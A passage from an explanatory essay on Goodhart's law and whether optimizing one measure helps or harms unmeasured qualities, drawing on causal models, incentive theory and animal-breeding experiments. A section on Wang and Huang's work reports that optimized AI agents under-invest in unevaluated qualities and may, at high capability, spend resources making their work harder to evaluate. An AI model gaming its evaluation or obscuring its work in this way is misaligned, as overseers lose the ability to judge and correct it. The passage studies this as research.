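### A trick that raises only the score

Most measures have several causes. Suppose mathematics scores also depend on a test-specific trick, T, such as drilling the question formats that examiners favor:

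M = C + T + e1 and Q = C + e2

Raising C by 1 still raises both M and Q by 1, but raising T by 1 raises only M. If a school raises C by ΔC and T by ΔT, its spillover per point of M is ΔC/(ΔC + ΔT). For example, if a school gains seven points in mathematics through better management and three through drilling, it also gains seven points in science. A school that gained all ten points through drilling would not improve in science.

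A shared cause predicts benign spillover only when the optimizer changes that cause. Evidence that C explains most of the existing differences between schools does not show that a school under pressure will change C, because the school may find T easier to change.

If no school drilled its students before the reward, T was the same everywhere and could not affect the correlation in the existing data. T is then the kind of overlooked cause that agents exploit in Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect. If every school starts to drill equally, the correlation stays at 0.5, just as it did with generous marking. If the amount of drilling varies between schools with a variance of 1, independently of C, the correlation falls to 0.41, even if every school has also become much better run and teaches far more science.

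### The three cases of causal Goodhart

The table compares Manheim and Garrabrant's three cases of causal Goodhart, assuming that the intervention sets the variable it changes to the same value in every school.

| Case | Diagram | Variable moved | Effect on Q | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause intervention | C causes M and Q | C | Q rises if C does | Zero |
| Intermediary intervention | Q causes X, which causes M | X | None | Zero |
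| Metric manipulation | M does not cause Q | M | None | Undefined, as M no longer varies |

In the first case, an intervention can raise the goal while weakening the correlation. In the original shared-cause example, suppose the authority brings every school up to C = 3. Average M and average Q both rise from 0 to 3. The remaining differences between schools come only from e1 and e2, which are independent, so the correlation falls to zero.

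The gain depends on the average of C, but the correlation depends on how much C varies between schools. Here the correlation equals Var(C)/(Var(C) + 1). If every school improves by 3, the variance of C doesn't change and the correlation stays at 0.5. If weaker schools improve more than stronger ones and the variance of C falls to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2, but average science still rises as much as average C. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign Goodhart is the corresponding case under selection.

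Now that the correlation is gone, if the authority funds the schools with the best mathematics scores, it will be choosing schools with a high e1, which has nothing to do with science. If C can't go any higher, schools that still want better scores will have to turn to T or something like it. The first push was benign, but more of the same pressure may achieve nothing or do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise warn that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones.

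Intermediary and metric interventions act downstream of Q, so they do not affect Q. Some of the correlation remains if, for example, a teacher alters only some of the grades.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that causal Goodhart doesn't require misunderstanding the system. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Mateusz, in a forum post for the organization Convergence Analysis, instead attributes all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about the causal diagram. These can be mistakes about structure (which arrows exist), function (how strongly one variable responds to another) or randomness (how the noise is distributed). Causal Goodhart is then an error of structure, such as overlooking the laboratory hours, and extremal Goodhart is an error of function,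 such as expecting each pay rise to bring as much happiness as the last.

The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship, while Mateusz defines a Goodhart failure as a disappointing result that makes us realize we should have intervened differently. An authority that knowingly raises C everywhere produces a Goodhart effect by the first definition, but not a Goodhart failure by the second, because it has no reason to regret what it did.

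*On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes that a machine-learning model that learns without accounting for causal structure ends up with a proxy that is misaligned with the true goal. The paper distinguishes three structures: classic confounding, which corresponds to the shared-cause diagram; a new structure called mirror confounding; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each includes the goal, the proxy and the covariates that the model learns from, and some include hidden variables.

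### Gaming and improvement

Researchers who study how people respond to scoring rules distinguish gaming, which raises only the score, from improvement, which also raises the quality the score is meant to track. Podimata (2025) surveys this research in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and uses credit scores as an example. Getting more credit cards may raise a person's score without making them more creditworthy, whereas paying off debt improves both. One branch of the research assumes that a person's true quality stays the same whatever they do. On that assumption, every response is gaming, and the designer's only task is to resist it.

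Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption and define improvement causally. Let Y be the quality of interest and f a published scoring rule. People see the rule and change their own features when the higher score is worth the cost. The improvement that f produces is

I(f) = average Y after people respond − average Y before

If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement. Otherwise it incentivizes gaming, whether it damages Y or leaves it unchanged. When the measure omits Y, I(f) is the spillover. Because I(f) is an average, large gains by a few people can hide gaming by many others.

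Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will become more skilled. If skilled engineers simply contribute more, extra contributions will raise the score and leave skill unchanged. Past data could show the same correlation either way. (The arrows don't settle everything, since Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based only on a non-causal feature can produce improvement if the costs are right.)

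They then prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as finding the direction of causal arrows. Suppose we know which variables are directly connected, but not which way the arrows point. Suppose we also have a procedure that takes the data and how hard each variable is to change, and either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists. To find the direction of the arrow between A and B, we run the procedure to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, the procedure returns a rule. If B causes A, changing A can't change B, so the procedure reports that no rule exists. Repeating this for each connection reveals the direction of every arrow.

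The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This holds in a broad family of models that add noise to each variable. It fails if, for example, the effect equals its cause multiplied by independent noise that averages zero.

Observational data do not generally reveal the direction of the arrows, so no procedure can always find good incentives from those data alone. In the school example, all three diagrams produce identical data, but if schools can change only M, rewarding mathematics improves science only in the diagram where M causes Q.

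Miller and colleagues say that the theorem is not a hardness result as such, because a designer trying to find the arrows faces only the usual limits of causal inference. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any quality and any costs, so an authority that wants one good rule for one quality could still find it by luck, or by copying a rule that worked elsewhere under similar conditions.

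*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when it is better to ignore a sibling measure, one that shares a cause with the outcome but doesn't affect it. In the paper's example, a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the bank can't see. If applicants don't react to the bank's rule, using education makes the predictions more accurate. If they do react, some may take a course to qualify for the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

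Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based only on causal features can classify everyone correctly after people respond to it, if the hidden variable affects the outcome only within a limited range of those features and people can change their features enough to leave that range. For example, suppose applicants repay if their income plus hidden family support is at least 10, and the support is either 0 or 4. For incomes from 6 up to 10, the bank can't tell who will repay. If it requires an income of 10 and applicants are able and willing to raise theirs by 4, everyone in that range moves up to 10 and repays. Applicants below 6 can't reach the threshold, and they would have defaulted with or without support. If applicants can raise their incomes by only 3, those with incomes from 6 up to 7 who have family support will be refused, although they would have repaid.

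In simulations, as people became more able to adapt, the most accurate rule put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. Under the stricter rule, fewer applicants get loans in the short term, and as a group they benefit only if a default would hurt them enough. The guarantee of no errors also no longer holds if the hidden variable affects repayment at every level of income.

### Learning the arrows from people's responses

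Published rules also generate evidence about causes, because people respond by changing the features that the rule rewards. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical university where applicants' high school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university rewards grades, applicants study more and do better once enrolled, which confirms that grades matter. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones, the correlation between cars and success weakens, and the university gives cars less weight when it next updates its formula.

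In this model, an outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and only features with a nonzero true weight affect it. An institution publishes estimated weights, and each person changes whichever feature raises their score most for the effort or money it takes. The institution later observes the outcomes and re-estimates the weights by least squares. Suppose only grades matter, but grades and cars, measured on a common scale, are always equal in the original data. A formula with weight α on grades and 1 − α on cars then fits equally well for every α, so the institution can't tell from the data which α is right. Once people start renting better cars, every formula that gives cars a positive weight predicts improvements that don't happen.

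Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimates for the features people have changed become accurate as observations accumulate. The institution learns nothing reliable about features that nobody has changed, so its formula can stay wrong. In one of their examples, the true weights on two features are 1 and 2, but the first published formula puts more weight on the feature whose true weight is 1. Everyone changes that feature, and a standard way of choosing between equally good fits then gives the other one a weight of zero, so no one ever has a reason to change the more valuable feature. The institution can eventually learn all the true weights by putting a large weight on some untried features at each update, but some people will then be rewarded for effort that turns out to be useless.

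This result is consistent with Miller and colleagues' theorem. Past observations can't supply the causal knowledge required to design good incentives, but people's responses to a rule amount to a series of interventions. The institution still has to observe the outcome, so a school authority that never tests science can't learn from its schools' responses whether rewarding mathematics helps science. The model also assumes that effects are linear and that changing one feature doesn't alter the others. It excludes outright cheating, because a student who cheats in an exam learns nothing even if studying would have helped.

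Yan and colleagues extend the idea to features that affect one another. Their method for a system with n features rewards each feature in turn and recovers the whole causal diagram after n rules. It assumes that people know the diagram themselves, that the first small change to any feature takes almost no effort, and that there are no unobserved shared causes. The last assumption excludes the shared-cause school example unless someone records C. When all effects and the effort required for changes are linear, another of their methods finds the best trade-offs between accurate prediction and improvement with at most 2n rules, without working out the diagram.

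Identifying causal structure with fewer assumptions takes much more testing. The forum post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that even randomized trials can't reveal it well unless they test every combination of factors. Ten possible changes to a school would require testing 1,024 combinations.

Learning from the results of its own actions can also help an AI system avoid mistaking a correlate for a cause. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) compares two kinds of reinforcement learning. An off-policy method, which can learn from behavior other than its own current behavior, was misled by a variable that was correlated with the goal but did not reliably cause it. An on-policy method, which learns from its current behavior, avoided this mistake. The comparison used a single toy example, so it can't establish how general the difference is.

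An authority considering a single reward doesn't need the full causal diagram. It can introduce the reward in randomly chosen schools and test science in all of them. The result would reflect whatever mixture of C and T the schools chose to change, although a larger reward might lead to a different mixture.

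## Effort, budgets and complementary qualities

A school can usually raise its mathematics score in several ways, and it has reason to choose the one that takes the least effort and money. The effect on science depends partly on whether the extra work in mathematics makes science easier or harder to teach.

The standard model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An agent, such as a teacher, divides effort among several tasks, and a principal, such as a school authority, can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a debate at the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

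### The multitask model

Suppose a teacher puts effort m into mathematics and q into science. The authority pays w for each unit of m and nothing for q. The teacher's own cost, in time and tiredness, is

C = ½(m² + 2kmq + q²)

where k lies between −1 and 1. One more unit of science effort costs the teacher km + q. When k is positive, the tasks are substitutes, because every hour spent on mathematics makes the next hour of science harder to find. When k is negative, they are complements, perhaps because a lesson prepared on reading graphs serves both classes.

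Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some unrewarded teaching anyway. (If they did none, a reward for mathematics would have no science teaching to displace.) Let the satisfaction they get from it be worth 1 per unit of effort in either subject. The teacher increases each kind of effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

m + kq = 1 + w

km + q = 1

Solving these equations with and without the reward gives its effects:

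change in m = w/(1 − k²)

change in q = −kw/(1 − k²)

Science effort rises by 0.67w when k is −0.5, stays the same when k is 0, and falls by 0.67w when k is 0.5. The table shows the results for a reward of 0.6.

| k | Relation | m before | m after | q before | q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Complements | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0 | Independent | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Substitutes | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

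Mathematics effort rises by 0.8 whether k is −0.5 or 0.5, because the increase depends only on k². An authority that watched only the mathematics score would see the same success in both cases.

The changes build up in steps. With k = −0.5, the reward first raises mathematics effort by 0.6. That makes science effort easier, so it rises by 0.3, which in turn makes mathematics effort easier and raises it by another 0.15, and so on until the totals reach 0.8 and 0.4. With k = 0.5, mathematics effort goes through the same steps, but science effort falls at each one. Economists call this general pattern LeChatelier's principle. *Lecture 6*, a set of economics notes from the University of Wisconsin, explains that a firm responds more to a price change in the long run than in the short run, whether its inputs are complements or substitutes. A school that can't change its science teaching until next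 year's timetable will therefore show no spillover of this kind in the first year.

The sign of k also affects how large the reward should be. If the authority can measure mathematics effort exactly, the best w in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is the value of a unit of mathematics effort minus k times the value of a unit of science effort. An authority that values both at 1 should set w at 1.5 when k is −0.5 and at 0.5 when k is 0.5. If k is 0.5 and science is worth more than twice as much as mathematics, the best reward is negative, even though the authority wants more of both.

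The model is best known for its pessimistic results, which come from a special case. In their main applications, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Under this assumption, they point out, a higher reward for one task always draws attention away from the others. In one example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and careful, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder enjoys working up to a point and, on a fixed wage, will divide that effort as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to stop taking care, so the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and why firms that pay them often monitor quality closely.

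They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for measured work can't draw effort away from unmeasured work. If the tasks are complements, however, dividing them this way could prevent work on the measured tasks from also improving the unmeasured ones.

### When two activities are complements

The quadratic cost is convenient, but the result doesn't depend on it. Let f(m, q) be the agent's payoff, meaning rewards and satisfaction minus costs. The two efforts are complements if raising m never reduces the benefit of raising q. In symbols, for any m′ ≥ m and q′ ≥ q,

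f(m′, q′) − f(m′, q) ≥ f(m, q′) − f(m, q)

Economists call this condition increasing differences. For a smooth payoff, it is equivalent to ∂²f/∂m∂q ≥ 0. In the teacher example, this derivative is −k, so the condition holds whenever k is zero or negative.

Topkis's theorem, which Yildiz (2010) proves in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, predicts how m and q respond to a higher reward. If the payoff has increasing differences in m and q, and a higher reward never reduces the benefit of raising either, then a higher reward never lowers the best choice of m or q. The theorem doesn't require smooth curves or diminishing returns, but it does require that if an agent could choose either of two combinations of m and q, the agent could also choose the larger m with the larger q, and the smaller m with the smaller q.

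A fixed timetable breaks this requirement. A school with ten hours to fill can spend all ten on mathematics or all ten on science, but it can't spend ten on each. Yildiz gives a budget limit of this form as an example of a constraint that fails the requirement. Even if mathematics makes science lessons more productive, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a school with fixed hours will teach more science.

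When an agent has only two tasks and they are substitutes, rewarding one lowers effort on the other. *Lecture 6* shows that this can fail with three tasks. Suppose a teacher also teaches history, and the cost has an interaction of 0.5 between mathematics and science, 0.5 between science and history, and 0.2 between mathematics and history, so each subject is a substitute for the other two. A reward of 1 for mathematics cuts science effort by 0.71 but raises history effort by 0.09, because the drop in science effort raises history effort more than the increase in mathematics effort lowers it. Rewarding one task can therefore improve an unmeasured quality that is its substitute, at the expense of a third quality.

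Two activities can also be complements over one range and substitutes over another. The example in *Lecture 6* is a factory where machines can replace workers, but a few skilled people have to maintain the machines. In a school, some extra mathematics might likewise make science lessons easier, while a lot of it might take up the time for those lessons. The spillover from rewarding mathematics would then be benign if the reward were small and harmful if it were large.

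It is hard to tell from observation alone whether real activities are complements. According to the same notes, Milgrom and Roberts found that American manufacturers tended to adopt programmable equipment, small production batches and short production cycles together. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied about 300 large American firms and found evidence that information technology, the organization of work and workers' skills are complements. Complements should cluster in this way, but good management could also lead a firm to adopt all of these practices even if they weren't complements, as in the shared-cause diagram. Field experiments have tested for complementarity more directly by rewarding one task and checking another.

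### Improvement from a non-causal score

Complementarity also explains how a score based only on a non-causal feature can produce improvement. In the example that Miller and colleagues use to show this, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and an institution scores people only on Z. To continue with their software company, X could be the study of programming methods, Y engineering skill and Z open-source contributions. The equations are Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise. Applicants can change X by a1 and Z by a2, at a cost of

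½(C11a1² + 2C12a1a2 + C22a2²)

with the costs scaled so that C11C22 − C12² = 1. If each unit of Z adds one point to the score, applicants do best with a1 = −C12 and a2 = C11. Skill rises one for one with study, so the improvement in Y is −C12.

For instance, if C11 and C22 are 1.25 and C12 is −0.75, applicants add 1.25 to their contributions and 0.75 to their study, and their skill improves by 0.75. This costs them 0.63, while the same contributions without any study would cost 0.98. If C12 were 0.75 instead, they would study less and their skill would fall by 0.75.

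This differs from Yan and colleagues' recommendation letters, where training is worthwhile because it makes people better at research, which strengthens the letter. Here, applicants set the final level of their contributions directly, so studying can't raise their score by making them more skilled. They study only because contributing then takes less effort.

Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, analyze a model in which effort on one feature changes others through a causal diagram. To find the total effect of one feature on another, they multiply the strengths of the arrows along each path between them and add the results. People in the model may be unsure of these strengths and of the scoring rule. They then favor features with high expected importance and low variance, which may not be the ones the institution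 wants them to change. By the same logic, a teacher who doubts that science lessons help with mathematics may not add any, even if they would help.

### The under-investment theorem

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI. They prove that any optimized AI agent puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation omits, whatever alignment method its developers use. This result seems to leave little room for benign spillover.

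Wang and Huang start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. Quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. However, the proof also depends on a more specific model:

- Production is separable, so each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, with diminishing returns.
- Total effort can't exceed a fixed budget B. The agent uses the whole budget, because more effort always improves something it values.
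- The agent gives each quality a weight that is partly the designer's and partly the evaluation's. An omitted quality keeps only a fraction of the weight the designer gives it.

"Too little" means less than in the ideal allocation, which is how the designer would divide the same budget.

The proof is by contradiction. The agent's weights are lowest, relative to the designer's, for the omitted qualities. If the agent gave one of these qualities more effort than the ideal, it would have to give every other quality more than the ideal too, because it equalizes the weighted return on another unit of effort across all qualities. The total would then exceed the budget.

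The assumptions of separable production and a binding budget exclude much of what could make spillover benign. Effort on M can't improve Q if production is separable, and each unit of effort on M leaves one fewer for Q if the budget binds. Even so, the theorem compares Q with its ideal level and doesn't establish whether Q is higher or lower than before.

To see the difference, suppose M and Q each equal the square root of the effort the agent puts into them, and the designer values them equally. The agent starts with 2 units of effort, split evenly. Under pressure to raise M, it then gives M twice as much weight as Q. Because of the square roots, M gets four times as much effort as Q.

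| | Budget | Effort on M | Effort on Q | M | Q | M + Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Under pressure, same budget | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| Under pressure, larger budget | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Ideal, larger budget | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

With a budget of 10, the agent gives Q 2 units of effort, when the ideal is 5. That is still twice as much as before, and any budget above 5 would leave Q higher than at the start.

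This improvement counts as spillover if the budget grew because the pressure to raise M made the agent work harder or more efficiently. If the budget would have grown to 10 anyway, and the agent would have split it evenly, then optimizing M left Q with three fewer units of effort than it would otherwise have received.

In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget raises effort on every quality if the weights stay the same and the agent already spends something on each. They conjecture that total value to the designer rises with the agent's capability, which they represent by B, up to some threshold. Beyond that threshold, they suggest, the agent starts spending resources to make its work harder to evaluate, and total value may fall.

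They also concede that qualities can be correlated in production. If effort spent on reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, and only one of them is evaluated, the other can "free-ride" on that effort. They argue that this weakens the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent still under-invests as long as some omitted qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

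That is plausible in many cases, but it doesn't follow from a proof that assumes separable production, and there are exceptions. Suppose an hour of mathematics teaching does half as much for science as an hour of science teaching, so that M = √m and Q = √(q + 0.5m). With ten hours to fill, M + Q is highest when all ten go to mathematics. A school rewarded only for mathematics would choose the same timetable, so it would not under-invest in science, although the two subjects are only partly linked. Yet if the school used to spend five hours on each, Q has fallen from 2.74 to 2.24, which is a harmful spillover even though the new allocation is ideal.

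Wang and Huang's second theorem concerns AI agents that use many tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool covers 36% of them with 10 tools but only 4% with 100. In the square-root example, the distortion shrinks as tools are added, although Wang and Huang conclude that it grows. If evaluated qualities still get twice the weight of omitted ones, each omitted quality receives 48% of its ideal effort with 10 tools and 89% with 100, because a smaller share of the qualities is drawing effort away from the rest. The number of omitted qualities therefore doesn't determine by itself how much effort each one loses.

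### Slack and the Pareto frontier

A fixed budget forces a trade-off only if the agent is already making good use of it. A system is at a Pareto optimum when improving any quality must make another worse, and the set of all these optima is the Pareto frontier.

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems start near this frontier. In its example of a nail factory, managers quickly agree to any change that improves one indicator without worsening the others. The remaining changes involve trade-offs, such as more nails against bigger ones, which the sales and quality departments argue about. Pushing for more nails must then make something else worse. In a factory with randomly chosen settings, however, the mould might be so large that it produced giant, useless nails, and a smaller one would give both more nails and better ones.

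The post's claim that optimizing one indicator from a Pareto optimum will harm "all the other objectives" is too strong, because the definition implies only that at least one of them gets worse. A school on the frontier might improve in both mathematics and science by cutting sport. As the post acknowledges, the overall result can also improve for a while. A factory that has been making too few nails out of perfectionism may get closer to the best balance by pushing for quantity.

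People also probably don't find and make all the easy improvements. *Lecture 6* quotes a study by Bloom and Van Reenen, who compared management practices across firms and countries and found many firms that seemed "extremely badly managed". Such firms probably have slack, meaning waste they could remove without giving anything up.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze what happens when an optimizer continues after no slack remains. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. They prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

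The proof assumes that increasing any attribute always uses more resources. This excludes cases like the teacher with k = −0.5, for whom adding some science effort can reduce the total resources used when science effort is low relative to mathematics effort. In such cases, optimizing only for mathematics would still leave some science effort.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that even in this model, people may end up better off than they started. In one of his examples, the two attributes are happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, their overall value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for an overall value of about 4.25. This is an improvement if both attributes start at 2, for a total of 4, but a loss if both start at 3, for a total of 6. The best possible total is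 about 6.64.

Starting with both at 2 uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources, so happiness can rise to 4 while beauty stays at 2, which brings the overall value to 6. At that point all the resources are in use. An optimizer that stopped at this frontier would have done no harm, but gaining the last quarter-point of happiness requires giving up all the beauty.

But beauty never rises in this example, so slack alone doesn't make spillover benign. The change that removes waste must also help the unmeasured quality. For example, a school that stops losing lesson time to disorder gains usable hours in every subject.

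At fixed resources, slack does seem to be a precondition for a benign spillover that costs nothing elsewhere. If mathematics and science both improve, and nothing else that people value gets worse, then the school could have had more of both from the start. Some of its resources were going to waste, even if only because nobody knew a better way to use them. Without slack, the gains require either more resources or a sacrifice somewhere else. When k is −0.5, the teacher in the multitask model supplies the extra resources, and the cost of the teacher's effort rises from 2 to 3.44. (Biologists use a similar model of animals that divide a limited supply of food between growth and reproduction.)

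Slack can also run out as pressure increases, just as a shared cause can reach its limit. A school that has already dealt with truancy and disorder may respond to a larger reward by cutting an hour of laboratory work to add an hour of mathematics.

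## Breeding experiments: selecting one trait and watching the others

For decades, animal breeders have selected parents on a single trait, such as milk yield, and recorded how the animals' other traits changed over many generations. They can keep an unselected line under the same conditions to see which changes would have happened without selection. A formula also predicts how much each unselected trait will change, so these experiments are an unusually clean test of ideas about how optimizing one measure affects others.

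Choosing parents is pure selection, so the covariance rule gives the resulting change in any trait among the parents. But offspring inherit only part of what made their parents stand out. Breeders therefore divide each trait into a breeding value, the part an animal passes on through its genes, and a remainder that comes mostly from feed, illness and luck.

### The correlated response

If breeders select only on M, the expected change in average Q per generation is the correlated response:

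change in average Q = i × h_M × h_Q × r × σ_Q

- i is the selection intensity, meaning how far the parents' average M lies above the population average, in standard deviations. Keeping the top 38% gives an intensity of about 1, and keeping the top 7% gives 1.92. If breeders select only among males, the effect is half as large.
- h_M and h_Q are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variance that comes from differences in breeding value.
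- r is the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between animals' breeding values for M and their breeding values for Q.
- σ_Q is the standard deviation of Q.

If the selection intensity is 1, both heritabilities are 0.36 and the genetic correlation is 0.5, Q rises by 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 standard deviations per generation. M rises by 0.36.

The formula follows from two regression lines. Parents that are i standard deviations above average on M have breeding values for M that are only i × h_M standard deviations above average, because M only partly reflects their genes. Their breeding values for Q are r times as many standard deviations above average. Multiplying by h_Q × σ_Q, the standard deviation of breeding values for Q, converts the result into units of Q. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses an equivalent formula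 from a textbook by Falconer and Mackay to predict how selecting beef cattle on methane emissions would change their feed intake and growth.

The correlation a farmer observes between two traits may have the opposite sign from the genetic correlation. Suppose the genetic correlation is −0.5, but the rest of the variation in the two traits has a correlation of +0.5, perhaps because well-fed animals do better on both. With heritabilities of 0.36, the observed correlation is 0.36 × (−0.5) + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.14. At a selection intensity of 1, the chosen parents average 0.14 standard deviations above the mean on Q, the unselected trait, while their offspring average 0.18 below it.

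### Acquisition and allocation

The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986) proposed a model that explains why two traits can correlate positively even when they compete for the same resources. An animal acquires total resources A and puts a share p into one trait and the rest into the other:

M = pA and Q = (1 − p)A

We can read A as general competence and p as allocation. Raising A increases both traits, so A is a shared cause. Raising p increases M and lowers Q by the same amount, so the traits trade off within any one animal.

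If p and A are independent, the covariance between the traits is

Cov(M, Q) = mean(p)(1 − mean(p)) × Var(A) − Var(p) × (Var(A) + mean(A)²)

The correlation is positive when the first term is larger than the second. This requires animals to vary enough in how much they acquire, relative to how much they vary in how they divide it. In the table, A averages 10 and p averages 0.5.

| Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of p | First term | Second term | Correlation of M and Q |
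|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 4.36 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.01 | −0.60 |

Each animal faces the same trade-off in every row, so a positive correlation like the one in the first row doesn't show that an animal could put more into M without losing Q.

The effect of breeding on Q depends on whether differences in A are inherited. Suppose they come entirely from luck in finding food, and genes affect only p. The observed correlation in the first row is still 0.35, but the genetic correlation is −1, because every gene that raises M does so by taking resources from Q. Selecting on M would then lower Q in each new generation.

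In practice, inherited differences in acquisition often seem to matter more than this. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) describes two meta-analyses that looked for trade-offs between functions such as reproduction and survival. One found little or no sign of them in observed traits. The other found none at the genetic level, where survival was, overall, positively correlated with other life-history traits. These are averages, so particular traits may still trade off strongly against each other.

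### Laying hens: selecting the whole cage

Hens in crowded cages often peck one another, sometimes to death. In *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) explain why breeding from the best individual hens can make this worse. Hens with good genes for their own survival may also be more aggressive, so their offspring make worse cage-mates.

Ellen and colleagues give each animal two breeding values, one for its direct effect on its own trait and one for its social effect on each cage-mate. In a group of n animals, the total is

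total breeding value = direct + (n − 1) × social

Suppose a bird's genes add 3 grams to its own weight but reduce the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates by 0.4 grams. Its total breeding value is 3 − 6 = −3 grams, although its own weight makes it look like a good bird to breed from.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir avoided this problem by caging each father's offspring together and selecting or rejecting the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Average egg weight did not change. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. An unselected control line had 9.1% mortality in the sixth generation, but those hens lived alone, so they don't show how unselected hens would have fared in group cages.

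Survival was at least partly measured in the hen experiment. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, describe the experiment as selection for both days of survival and egg production. Even a count of eggs per hen housed partly measures survival, since dead hens lay no eggs. Feather condition is a better example of a quality that improved without being part of the criterion. The group-selected hens had nearly perfect feathers. When breeders instead selected individual hens from the same original population, egg production fell, while feather pecking and deaths increased.

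Pecking probably explains both results. Across cages, less pecking leads to more eggs, fewer deaths and better feathers, so pecking is a shared cause of all three. Within a cage, however, an aggressive hen may do well at its neighbors' expense. Whether breeders score individual hens or whole cages can therefore determine whether the unmeasured traits improve or worsen.

Muir and colleagues tested the theory more precisely by selecting quail for weight at 43 days, housing 16 birds to a cage. Some birds lived with relatives and others with unrelated birds. Over 17 short breeding cycles, weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% and 8.5% respectively. (A dead bird counted as weighing zero, so this measure also included some information about survival.)

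Their genetic estimates explain most of the gap. The variance of direct effects was 24.6, the variance of social effects was 1.04 and the covariance between them was −1.2. According to Ellen and colleagues' formula for selecting birds on their own weight, the gain among unrelated birds is proportional to

24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

Harm to cage-mates thus cancels almost three-quarters of the direct gain. Among half-siblings, the corresponding figure is 60.6, because a bird with aggressive genes tends to live with relatives that share them and whose aggression lowers its own weight. When adjusted for the wider spread of weights in those cages, the formula predicts a gain about eight times as large as among unrelated birds. The observed gain was ten times as large, although the experiment estimated breeding values with a more elaborate method than using the birds' own weights.

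*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers selected quail on direct effects alone. After 23 cycles, the birds were no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. A second line, selected on direct and social effects together, gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

### Dairy cattle: more milk and fewer pregnancies

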